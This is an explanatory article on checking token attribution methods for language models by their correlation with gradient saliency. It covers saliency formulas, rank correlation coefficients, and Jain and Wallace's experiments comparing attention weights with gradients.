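# Correlation with Gradient Saliency as a Test of Token Attribution Methods

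## Token attribution and the problem of checking it

A token attribution method gives each word or word-piece of a text a score for how much it contributed to a language model's output. Developers use these scores to trace errors, and other people may need them when a model helps make a decision. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) describes a social media post that a model has removed as misinformation. If the post's author appeals, a moderator must read the entire post to work out why the model flagged it. Scores that mark the problematic passage would save time, but wrong scores would send the moderator to the wrong passage. One common way to check a method is to compute a second set of scores, called gradient saliency, from the derivatives of the model's output and measure how closely the two sets correlate. Researchers have used a high correlation to recommend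 a method and a low one to reject it.

### From a review to a prediction

A sentiment classifier labels film reviews, such as "what a waste of time", as positive or negative. Much of the research on attribution uses the language model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2019) or one of its relatives. BERT's software first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while others are split, so "playing" becomes "play" and "##ing", with the hash marks showing that the piece continues a word. The five words of the example review stay whole. The software adds a classification token (CLS) at the front and a separator at the end, which makes seven tokens.

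Each token then becomes an embedding, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. The embedding is the sum of three learned lists, one for the token, one for its position and one for the text segment it belongs to. This step makes gradient methods possible. Unlike the word "waste" itself, the numbers in its embedding can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the output has a derivative with respect to them.

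The embeddings pass through twelve layers. In each layer, every token's vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all seven tokens, and a further transformation then acts on each position separately. The weights in the mixture, called attention weights, are positive and sum to one for each position. For example, the weights for CLS might include 0.4 on "waste" and 0.1 on "time". Each layer has twelve units called heads, which compute their own attention weights in parallel, so one run on the review produces 144 tables of weights.

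Those weights can't simply be read as the explanation, because information from different tokens mixes more and more from layer to layer, as *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) points out. After the first layer, the vector at the position of "waste" already contains some information from "what" and "time". By the last layer the vector is a blend, so a large attention weight on that position applies to the whole blend rather than to "waste" alone.

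The classifier uses only the final vector at the CLS position. A small output layer, which developers add when they adapt BERT to a task, multiplies that vector by a matrix of weights and gives one number per class. These numbers, called logits, can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive" give a probability of 0.953 that the review is negative.

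An attribution method can take either the logit or the probability as the output to explain, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that both are in common use. The choice affects the scores. Suppose that deleting a word shrinks the gap between the two logits by 3. If the gap was 3, the probability falls from 0.953 to 0.5. If the gap was 9, the probability falls from 0.9999 to 0.9975, and a score based on probability would make the word look almost irrelevant, although the gap shrinks by the same amount in both cases.

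Chatbots and other text generators have broadly the same parts as small classifiers. Their attention runs only to earlier tokens, and their output layer gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, so an attribution concerns the choice of a particular next token. Attribution research has extended to these models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, scores the tokens of a prompt against a fixed response in six large models. Small classifiers are easier to think about, though, and are still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) covers them in a survey of fast decision-making models.

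### What the scores are supposed to mean

For the example review, an attribution method might return 0.05 for "what", 0.02 for "a", 0.70 for "waste", 0.03 for "of" and 0.20 for "time". Software usually shows these scores as a heatmap, with higher-scoring words shaded darker. Many comparisons between methods use only the order of the words by score, which here is "waste", "time", "what", "of", "a".

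A single number per token leaves out much of what a large network does. It treats the tokens' contributions as separate quantities, which Neely and colleagues describe as a common simplifying assumption. The assumption fits poorly even in a phrase as short as "not bad", where each word's contribution depends heavily on the other.

A set of scores can be good in two different ways, and *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticises researchers for often confusing them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Suppose that most training sentences beginning with "what a" were complaints, and that the classifier's output on the example depends mainly on "what". A heatmap with "waste" in the darkest colour would be plausible to almost any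 reader but unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with an explanation does not establish its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and would make better decisions, even though every heatmap misrepresented what the model had used.

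They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation that loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks or kinds of input. A correlation coefficient can give a graded answer, though it may not measure faithfulness.

### No answer key

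Some models have a true contribution for each word. If a classifier adds up one fixed weight per word, the contribution of "waste" to the total is its weight. BERT's 110 million parameters can all be inspected too, but none of them is the contribution of "waste" to this review, because that contribution depends on the rest of the sentence through twelve layers of nonlinear arithmetic. There may not even be a single correct number. When a review contains both "dull" and "boring", and either word alone would be enough for a negative label, knowing exactly how the model behaves doesn't settle how to divide the credit between them.

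Researchers therefore rely on substitutes. The oldest is comparison with human judgement. Annotators mark the words that support the label, and a method scores well if it picks out the same words. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this measures plausibility.

Another substitute is to change the input and see how the output changes. The simplest version, leave-one-out, deletes one token, runs the model again and scores the token by how much the output falls. If the probability of "negative" drops from 0.95 to 0.60 when "waste" is deleted, then "waste" scores 0.35. Abnar and Zuidema used a variant they call blank-out, which replaces the token with a placeholder for an unknown word. Leave-one-out is itself an attribution method, but researchers can also use its scores as a reference against which to compare other methods.

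A removal test applies the same idea to a whole ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, defined two versions. Write p(x) for the probability of the predicted class on the full text x, and r for the tokens that the method ranks highest:

- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r), where a large drop counts in the method's favour;
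- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone), where a small drop does.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both depend on how many tokens go into r. DeYoung and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens and averaged the results, including the untouched text as a sixth point where the drop is zero. If the five comprehensiveness scores are 0.02, 0.10, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60, the average is 1.37 divided by 6, or about 0.23. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) and compute it for both measures. A higher AOPC means a better ranking for comprehensiveness, where the top-ranked tokens are removed, but a worse one for sufficiency, where only those tokens are kept. The idea came from image classification, where *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) destroyed regions of a picture in order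 of their supposed relevance and tracked the classifier's output. One difficulty with removal tests is that a text with missing tokens may be unlike anything in the training data.

The ERASER results show how far the substitutes can diverge. DeYoung and colleagues scored the same models' tokens by attention and by simple gradients. Attention matched the human annotators better on six of the seven datasets. Gradients did better on comprehensiveness on all seven; for film reviews they scored 0.142, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for a random order. This fits the view that attention is more plausible than faithful, which is how DeYoung and colleagues read it. But some of the gaps are tiny, and attention did better on five datasets when measured by sufficiency, which is also supposed to measure faithfulness.

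Such a reversal can occur even when the data aren't noisy. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations of the same output in opposite order. They think the general requirement of faithfulness leaves several choices open, and that each test reflects different choices. Anyone who reports that a method is faithful therefore has to say which test they used.

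Planted evidence comes closest to providing a known correct attribution. The experimenter builds a dataset in which a known feature determines the label, trains a model on it and checks whether the attribution method finds that feature. However, Chaszczewicz (2023) notes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that success on such a dataset does not necessarily carry over to real data.

The remaining option is to compare the new method with an established one. This requires only a method that people already trust, without annotators, a special dataset or damaged inputs.

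### Why gradients became the reference

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020), which argues against using attention as explanation, gives the reasons gradient saliency took that role. A gradient reflects the whole path from the input embeddings to the output, including the parts of each layer outside attention, while attention weights describe a single point in the computation. The gradient also comes from the model being examined, without human opinion about which words ought to matter.

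The gradient also takes little computation. Training a neural network already requires a backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back through the layers. Continuing that pass to the embeddings gives the derivatives for every token at once, and Bastings and Filippova note that this takes one line of code. Leave-one-out needs a separate run for each token plus one for the intact text. The IMDB film reviews used in *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) average 179 tokens, so leave-one-out needs about 180 forward passes per review, while the gradient needs one forward and one backward pass.

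*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) says that gradient methods have not displaced attention-based ones mainly because they require so much computation. It reports that a gradient method took two hours on 256 examples, against five seconds for all the attention-based methods tested. But that method takes derivatives between the hidden vectors of every layer, which requires much more computation than ordinary saliency, so computing time is a weak objection to ordinary saliency.

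The third attraction is that a gradient has a definite meaning, which is the rate at which the output changes when the embedding changes very slightly. Jain and Wallace chose gradients and leave-one-out for comparison because both are measures "with known semantics", but added that these measures are not enough by themselves to interpret a neural model. The effect of tiny adjustments to an embedding is different from the contribution of a whole word, so a gradient can have a known meaning without measuring what people want to know.

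To run the test, a researcher applies the method being tested and gradient saliency to the same model and text, ranks the tokens by each set of scores, and computes a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result is the average correlation over a few hundred or a few thousand texts. Jain and Wallace used this test to argue against attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema, and later Modarressi and colleagues, used it to support new methods. Modarressi and colleagues explicitly reported the correlation as a measure of faithfulness.

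Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), who criticized this practice in *Order in the Court*, named it "agreement as evaluation". They argued that no attribution method is fit to be the standard for the rest, and that unless the true ranking is known from another source, a rank correlation shows only whether two rankings are similar.

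## How saliency scores and their correlation with another method are computed

Computing a correlation with gradient saliency requires choosing an output to differentiate, a formula that turns each token's gradient into one score, and a coefficient that compares those scores with the candidate method's. These choices can differ between papers, and some of them can change the correlation from positive to negative.

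### Choosing the output

Gradient saliency is the derivative of a single number, which for a classifier is usually the logit or probability of one class. That class may be the one the model predicted or the true class, meaning the label in the dataset. Modarressi and colleagues used the true class. The distinction matters only when the classifier is wrong. If it labels a positive review negative, saliency for "positive" describes the score of a class that the model did not predict.

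*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced saliency maps for image classifiers and computed them from logits. The paper explains this choice when describing a related technique, which generates an image that maximises a class's output. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of the other classes fall, and the technique was meant to produce an image of the class itself.

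The effect of the choice on token rankings follows from the chain rule. Write z for the logit of the chosen class, p for its probability and ∇ for the gradient with respect to one token's embedding. If k runs over all the classes, then

∇ log p = ∇z − Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

∇p = p × ∇ log p

In the second equation, p is the same for every token in the text, so switching from the log-probability to the probability multiplies all the gradients by the same positive number and leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged. Switching from the logit to the log-probability can change the ranking, because the sum in the first equation differs from token to token. For example, if every small change to the embedding of "film" moves the "positive" and "negative" logits by equal amounts, the word has a nonzero gradient for each logit but a zero gradient for both probabilities.

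Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared logits with probabilities and found little difference for gradient saliency. Their classifiers compute each probability from a single logit, so ∇p = p(1 − p)∇z and the two rankings must be identical. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found much larger differences when attributing a language model's answers to 120 questions. The Spearman correlation was only 0.47 between rankings based on the log-probability and the probability, and 0.57 between those based on the logit and the log-probability. But Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients over many altered inputs. In ordinary saliency, which uses a single input, switching from the log-probability to the probability multiplies every token's gradient by the same p, so the correlation between the two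 rankings must be 1. With Integrated Gradients, p varies among the inputs, so the rankings can differ.

With two classes, the probabilities sum to one, so their gradients are equal and opposite. A score that uses only the size of the gradient is therefore the same for both classes. A signed score changes sign from one class to the other, which reverses the ranking and would turn a correlation of 0.6 with a fixed set of candidate scores into −0.6.

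Some researchers differentiate the training loss instead. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p for the true class, so its gradient is the gradient of log p with the sign reversed. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, define saliency using a class score but describe their sentiment heatmaps as derivatives of the loss.

For a text generator, the natural output is the logit or log-probability of the next token. For an answer of several tokens, one choice is to add up their log-probabilities. *ABLE* (2026), which builds a profile of each language model from its attributions, does this for each multiple-choice option, so each token of the question has a separate score for every option.

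### From a gradient to a score

A backward pass from the chosen output gives each token a gradient with one entry for each number in its embedding. Here xₖ is the kth number in a token's embedding, and gₖ is the derivative of the output with respect to xₖ.

Simonyan and colleagues justified the use of derivatives by analogy with a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values. There, the size of a pixel's weight shows how strongly the output depends on that pixel. A deep network is not linear, but for small changes δ to a particular input its output y is approximately so, with the derivatives as weights:

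y(x + δ) ≈ y(x) + Σₖ gₖδₖ

A pixel in a colour image has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues kept the one with the largest absolute value.

Li and colleagues applied the idea to text. They trained recurrent networks, an older kind of model that reads a sentence word by word, to recognise sentiment from embeddings of 60 numbers. Their heatmaps have a row for each word and a cell for each number, coloured by the absolute value of the derivative. In "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stands out. A heatmap can show this without a single score for each word, but ranking the words requires one. In a larger model with vectors of 1,000 numbers, they averaged the values for each word.

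Researchers have since reduced the plain gradient in several ways:

- the sum, Σₖ gₖ, or the mean, which is the sum divided by the length of the embedding;
- the L1 norm, Σₖ |gₖ|;
- the L2 norm, √(Σₖ gₖ²).

The sum and the mean always produce the same order of tokens, and so do the L1 norm and the mean absolute value. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) omits the square root from the L2 norm, which doesn't affect the order either. Ferrando and colleagues give a general formula for the norm with exponent q, (Σₖ |gₖ|^q)^(1/q). As q grows, the result approaches the largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues used for pixels.

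The L2 norm has a clear geometric meaning, since changing the embedding by a small distance ε can change the output by at most about ε times the norm. The sum is harder to justify because it measures the response to raising every number in the embedding by the same amount, which is an arbitrary direction, and because positive and negative derivatives cancel. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a sum of 0 but an L2 norm of 4.24. Bastings and colleagues inserted artificial words that determined the label into short film reviews and trained BERT on them. The L1 and L2 norms ranked the inserted word first in 99 per cent of test reviews, but the mean did so in only 41 to 43 per cent.

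Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas (2014), in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents*, derived a score that uses the embedding as well as the gradient. They represented a word as a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the table of embeddings by this list picks out the embedding of the word. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to the 1 is

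Σₖ gₖxₖ

This is the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Raising the 1 to 1.01 makes the embedding one per cent longer without changing its direction, so the dot product measures how the output responds to lengthening the embedding. Setting δ = −x in the linear approximation shows that the dot product also estimates how far the output would fall if zeros replaced the embedding. This estimate takes less computation than the kind of leave-one-out score it approximates, but it can be inaccurate because replacing a whole embedding is not a small change. Denil and colleagues used the absolute value of the dot product as a word's score. They scored sentences in the same way to rank them within a film review.

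This is one of two formulas that researchers call gradient × input. Modarressi and colleagues multiply the gradient and the embedding number by number and then take the L2 norm of the result:

√(Σₖ (gₖxₖ)²)

The score of token i is ‖∂y/∂eᵢ ⊙ eᵢ‖₂, where eᵢ is the token's embedding and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The norm squares the products before adding them, so positive and negative products don't cancel. A token can therefore score highly even if the dot product of its gradient and embedding is zero.

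BERT forms each input embedding by adding token, position and segment parts, so the gradient is the same for the sum as for each part. Both versions of the product, however, depend on whether the researcher multiplies that gradient by the whole sum or only by the token part. The plain gradient norm doesn't depend on this choice.

An experiment in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) shows how much the reduction can matter. They trained two multilingual models to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. They then gave the models the same sentence pairs in English and in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, and correlated the scores of matching words. The average Spearman correlation was 0.06 when they averaged the products of gradient and input over the embedding dimensions, which gives the same ranking as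 the signed dot product. It was 0.72 when they took the L2 norm of the same products.

Zaman and Belinkov interpret consistency between translations as faithfulness, which would strongly favour the L2 norm. However, scores that reflected only word frequency would also be consistent between translations. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, chose the dot product because a vector norm performed much worse in their preliminary tests. Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 norm of the plain gradient for finding simple word patterns that BERT has learned. These recommendations come from different models and tests and don't settle which formula should be the standard.

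### Saliency for a generated token

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient attribution to LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with one to four billion parameters. Each model produces a final hidden vector h at the last position. The output layer has a row of weights w for each token in the vocabulary, and the dot product of w and h is that token's logit.

Each input token has a Jacobian J, a table of the derivatives of each number in h with respect to each number in the token's embedding. Computing the full table would take one backward pass for each number in h. The gradient of a single logit is wᵀJ, a weighted sum of the table's rows, and one backward pass from the logit computes it for all the input tokens. Liu and colleagues call the L2 norm of wᵀJ Semantic Scope, which is the plain gradient norm applied in a new setting. In one of their examples, it attributes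 LLaMA's prediction that a person is "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

Replacing w with another direction changes what the scores explain. Liu and colleagues' Temperature Scope uses the direction of h and attributes the length of h, which controls how sharply the probabilities concentrate on a few tokens. Their Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to h most alters the whole distribution. Both are gradient scores, but neither concerns a particular next token, so a candidate method that explains one token's logit need not agree with them.

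Liu and colleagues also test a baseline called Input × Gradient, which they compute with Modarressi and colleagues' formula. In the same year, *ABLE* used the name Gradient × Input for the signed dot product.

### Three rankings of four words

An invented example shows how much the formulas' scores can differ. Suppose a classifier takes "not a good film" as input and each embedding has two numbers.

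| Token | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm of gradient | Absolute dot product | L2 norm of product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | (1, −2) | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 0 | 2.83 |
| a | (0.1, 0.1) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| good | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| film | (1, 0) | (0.5, 2) | 2.06 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient norm ranks the words in the order "a", "not", "film", "good". The absolute dot product ranks them "good", "film", "a", "not". The L2 norm of the product ranks them "not", "good", "film", "a".

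The word "a" has the largest gradient but a very short embedding, so it ranks first only when the formula leaves out the embedding. For "not", the two products of gradient and embedding components are 2 and −2. They cancel in the dot product, which ranks the word last, but not in the L2 norm of the product, which ranks it first.

The high score for "not" also depends on the axes the model uses to store its embeddings. If the space is rotated so that the embedding lies along the first axis, the embedding changes from (1, −2) to (2.24, 0) and the gradient becomes (0, 2.24). Both products are then zero, and so is their norm. A network that stored rotated embeddings and rotated them back before its first layer would give the same outputs on every text, but "not" would drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The dot product and the L2 norm of the plain gradient would not change.

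### The correlation coefficients

Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the scores that two methods give to token i in a text of n tokens, and let ā and b̄ be the averages of those scores over the text. Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line:

r = Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σᵢ (bᵢ − b̄)²)

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on the tokens' ranks instead of their scores. If no tokens tie, and dᵢ is the difference between token i's two ranks, the formula simplifies to

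ρ = 1 − 6Σᵢ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ compares the tokens in pairs. Let C be the number of pairs that both methods put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs altogether, so without ties

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

In the example, the gradient norm ranks "not" second, "a" first, "good" fourth and "film" third. The absolute dot product ranks them fourth, third, first and second. The differences are 2, 2, 3 and 1, whose squares add up to 18. Spearman's ρ is therefore 1 − 108/60, or −0.8. The other comparisons work in the same way:

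| Scores compared | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| gradient norm and dot product | −0.8 | −0.67 | −0.78 |
| gradient norm and L2 norm of product | −0.4 | −0.33 | −0.51 |
| dot product and L2 norm of product | −0.2 | 0 | 0.17 |

A method's correlation with saliency depends on which variant of saliency the researcher specifies. For example, if a candidate method ranks the words "good", "film", "a", "not", in that order, its Spearman correlation is 1 with the absolute dot product, −0.8 with the gradient norm, and −0.2 with the L2 norm of the product.

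The bottom row of the table shows that the choice of coefficient also matters. Pearson's r is positive there because both formulas give "good" a high score, and r depends on the size of that score, while Spearman's ρ depends only on its rank. Omitting the square root from an L2 norm doesn't change the ranking, so it leaves ρ and τ unchanged but can alter r.

Ding and Koehn used Pearson's r to compare a language model's saliency scores before and after a harmless substitution, such as replacing "nun" and "son" with "woman" and "boy". Both sets of scores came from the same method. Scores from different methods may be on unrelated scales, and a rank correlation does not assume that one is a linear function of the other.

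### Signs and ties

Taking absolute values or norms discards the direction of a token's influence. For this reason, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) used a signed dot product in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*. They point out that absolute gradients show how sensitive an output is to a token, but not whether the token supports that output.

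Whether to use signed or absolute saliency depends on what the other method's scores mean. Attention weights cannot be negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it. Suppose that saliency for "positive" gives "charming" 0.8, "plot" 0.1 and "dull" −0.9, and that an attention method ranks the words "dull", "charming", "plot" from highest to lowest. The Spearman correlation is 1 with the absolute saliency scores but −0.5 with the signed ones. Signed saliency lowers the attention method's correlation because attention weights have no sign, while absolute saliency loses the information that "dull" counts against the label.

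Ties arise when a method gives several tokens the same score, for instance by setting all but a few to zero. The usual solution is to give tied tokens the average of the ranks they occupy and compute Spearman's ρ as Pearson's r on those ranks, because the shorter formula is no longer exact. Kendall's τ-b, a variant of τ, accounts for ties by replacing the denominator with √((P − A)(P − B)), where P is the total number of pairs and A and B are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking.

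Even with the correct formula, ties can limit the highest possible correlation. Mohebbi and colleagues swapped two neighbouring words in each sentence and correlated the attribution scores with a list containing 1 for each token in the swapped pair and 0 for every other token. In a ten-token sentence with two swapped tokens, an attribution method that ranks those two highest and produces no tied scores reaches a Spearman correlation of only 0.70. In a twenty-token sentence, the maximum is 0.52. Correlations for the same sentence can still be compared, which is how Mohebbi and colleagues mainly used the measure, but a value of 0.5 means something different from 0.5 between two rankings without ties.

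### Special tokens and the length of the text

Including special tokens, such as BERT's CLS and separator or the markers that chat software puts around each speaker's turn, can change the correlation drastically. In the four-word example, the gradient norm and the dot product have a correlation of −0.8. If both also rank CLS first and the separator second, the differences in rank among the review's words stay the same, but n rises from four to six and the correlation becomes 0.49.

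A special token can also lower the correlation between two methods that agree on the words. If both rank n words identically, but one puts CLS first and the other puts it last, the correlation over all the tokens is 1 − 6/(n + 2), which is 0 for a four-word text and 0.73 for a twenty-word text.

These tokens can take a large share of the scores. In Nguyen's experiment with Integrated Gradients, chat-template tokens received 36 per cent of the total attribution, compared with 25 per cent for the user's question. Much of the template tokens' share went to the beginning-of-text token, which often acts as an attention sink, meaning that it receives large attention weights although it carries no content. A further 29 per cent went to words the model had already generated, which raises the question of whether a comparison should cover the whole context or only the prompt. With an ordinary gradient,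 leaving out the generated words doesn't change the prompt tokens' scores, but it does change which tokens enter the correlation.

In a short text, two unrelated rankings can easily look similar. Four tokens can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of these have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.8 with any fixed ranking, so chance alone produces such a value one time in six. For unrelated rankings of n tokens without ties, the correlation has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1). That is 0.58 for four tokens, 0.23 for twenty and 0.07 for the 179 tokens of an average IMDB review.

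In long texts, the many unimportant tokens can affect Spearman's ρ more than the few important ones, because ρ gives a swap between the 60th and 61st tokens the same weight as a swap between the first and second. If two methods agree exactly on the top five tokens of a 100-token text and order the other 95 at random, their expected correlation is only 0.14, even though they identify the same words as most important. Nguyen therefore also reports the overlap between the five highest-ranked tokens, but this measure ignores everything below fifth place.

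### Averaging over texts

Modarressi and colleagues correlate each text's saliency scores with the candidate method's scores for the final CLS vector, then average the correlations over all texts. Averaging removes most of the chance variation. If the two methods' token rankings were unrelated, the standard deviation of the mean correlation over 1,000 twenty-token texts would be below 0.01. But the mean can hide differences between texts. A mean of 0.5 may come from a correlation near 0.5 on every text, or from 0.9 on half of them and 0.1 on the rest, perhaps because the methods' scores differ more on sentences with negation. Modarressi and colleagues report the standard deviation across texts with each mean, which gives some indication of this spread.

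Averages from different papers are comparable only if the earlier choices match. Abnar and Zuidema evaluated attention rollout, which multiplies the attention tables of successive layers, on sentences from film reviews, and so did Modarressi and colleagues. But as Modarressi and colleagues explain in a footnote, Abnar and Zuidema used the sum of the gradients and DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, while they themselves used the L2 norm of the gradient–embedding product and BERT itself. The two papers therefore measured agreement with different reference scores.

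## Rejecting attention weights because they disagree with gradients

Researchers have often used heatmaps of attention weights to show which words mattered to a prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction faithfully, they should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and a different set of weights should produce a different prediction. Neither held consistently in their experiments.

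### The models and the reference scores

Their main model is older and simpler than BERT. A bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), which is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, produces a hidden vector hₜ for each word t. A small attention module scores these vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights αₜ. The output is

y = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

where θ is a list of learned weights and σ converts the result into a probability. Each text has only one set of attention weights, so the experimenter doesn't have to choose among layers and heads. Jain and Wallace also trained an averaging model, which replaces the BiLSTM with a layer that transforms each word's embedding separately. There, hₜ contains information about word t alone. In the BiLSTM it can contain information about any word in the text.

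They used twelve datasets. Seven require a choice between two labels:

- the sentiment of single sentences (SST) and of whole film reviews (IMDB);
- whether a tweet mentions an adverse drug reaction;
- hockey or baseball in 20 Newsgroups, and world or business news in AG News;
- diabetes or no diabetes, and acute or chronic anaemia, in hospital discharge summaries.

Four more datasets test question answering, one with CNN articles and three with short artificial stories from bAbI. In the last dataset, SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another.

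The gradient score is the absolute dot product of gradient and embedding, the formula that Denil and colleagues used. Jain and Wallace changed one thing, however. A word xₜ can affect the weighted sum in two ways, by altering the hidden vectors or by moving attention from one vector to another:

Σₛ αₛ(∂hₛ/∂xₜ) + Σₛ (∂αₛ/∂xₜ)hₛ

They cut the backward pass at the attention module, which removes the second term. In "dull but charming", the word "but" might affect the output partly by drawing attention to "charming", and the cut gradient leaves out that effect. They argue that because a heatmap displays particular attention weights, the natural question is how the output responds to a small change in a word while those weights stay fixed.

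Leave-one-out, their other reference, has no such restriction, because the attention weights can change when the model runs without the word. The score is the total variation distance between the model's outputs with and without the word, which for two classes equals the absolute change in either class's probability.

### The correlations

For each text, Jain and Wallace computed Kendall's τ between the attention weights and each reference score, then averaged the results within each class. Where the class averages differ, the table gives their range.

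| Dataset | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
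| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, three tasks | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

Two rankings without ties put a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all word pairs in the same order. A τ of 0.40 therefore means agreement on 70 per cent of pairs, and 0.08 means 54 per cent, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. The averaging model's 0.81 on anaemia means agreement on about 90 per cent.

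The BiLSTM correlations with gradients are weak, but most are statistically significant. On IMDB the correlation is significant for nearly every review, while on SST it is significant for fewer than 60 per cent of sentences. Jain and Wallace attribute such differences mainly to length. For unrelated rankings, τ has a standard deviation of about 0.17 at SST's average of 19 tokens and 0.05 at IMDB's 179, so a τ of 0.37 on an IMDB review is clearly above zero.

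The leave-one-out figures are close to the gradient figures, usually a little lower. Since leave-one-out lets attention change, holding attention fixed cannot be the main cause of the weak correlations.

### Whether noise explains them

In a long text, the order of the many unimportant words can dominate Kendall's τ, as it can Spearman's ρ. An average IMDB review has 15,931 word pairs, of which 89 per cent include none of the ten highest-ranked words. If attention and gradients ranked the same ten words highest, in the same order, but ordered 35 per cent of the pairs without those words differently, τ would be only 0.37.

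Jain and Wallace acknowledge that irrelevant words could be lowering the correlations, but offer two observations against this explanation. First, gradients correlate more strongly with leave-one-out than with attention, by about 0.25 on average across the datasets. Leave-one-out also correlates more strongly with gradients than with attention, by over 0.2, except on SNLI. They argue that irrelevant words should lower all of these correlations equally. Second, attention's correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher in the averaging model than in the BiLSTM, although both models processed the same texts with the same irrelevant words.

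The agreement between gradients and leave-one-out is weaker evidence against attention weights than it looks. The dot product of gradient and embedding approximates a kind of leave-one-out score, so the two have a mathematical reason to agree, even on the order of unimportant words. Attention has no such connection with leave-one-out, and randomness among the unimportant words could by itself lower its correlations. The agreement also doesn't independently confirm that either measure is right, because related measures can share an error. Jain and Wallace leave open the possibility that attention agrees well with the other measures on the top few words only.

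### Replies that accept the correlations

The best-known reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), calls the correlation experiments "convincing" and criticises the experiments with alternative attention weights. In one of those, a model gave a negative review containing "what a waste of time" a score of 0.01 and put much of its attention on "waste". Jain and Wallace found weights that favoured "was" instead and left the score at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that such weights, chosen separately for each text, don't come from any trained model. They add that attention may be one explanation among several, so the existence of another does not make it false. They don't extend this point to the correlations, but if a prediction has several legitimate explanations, a ranking can also differ from the gradient's without being wrong.

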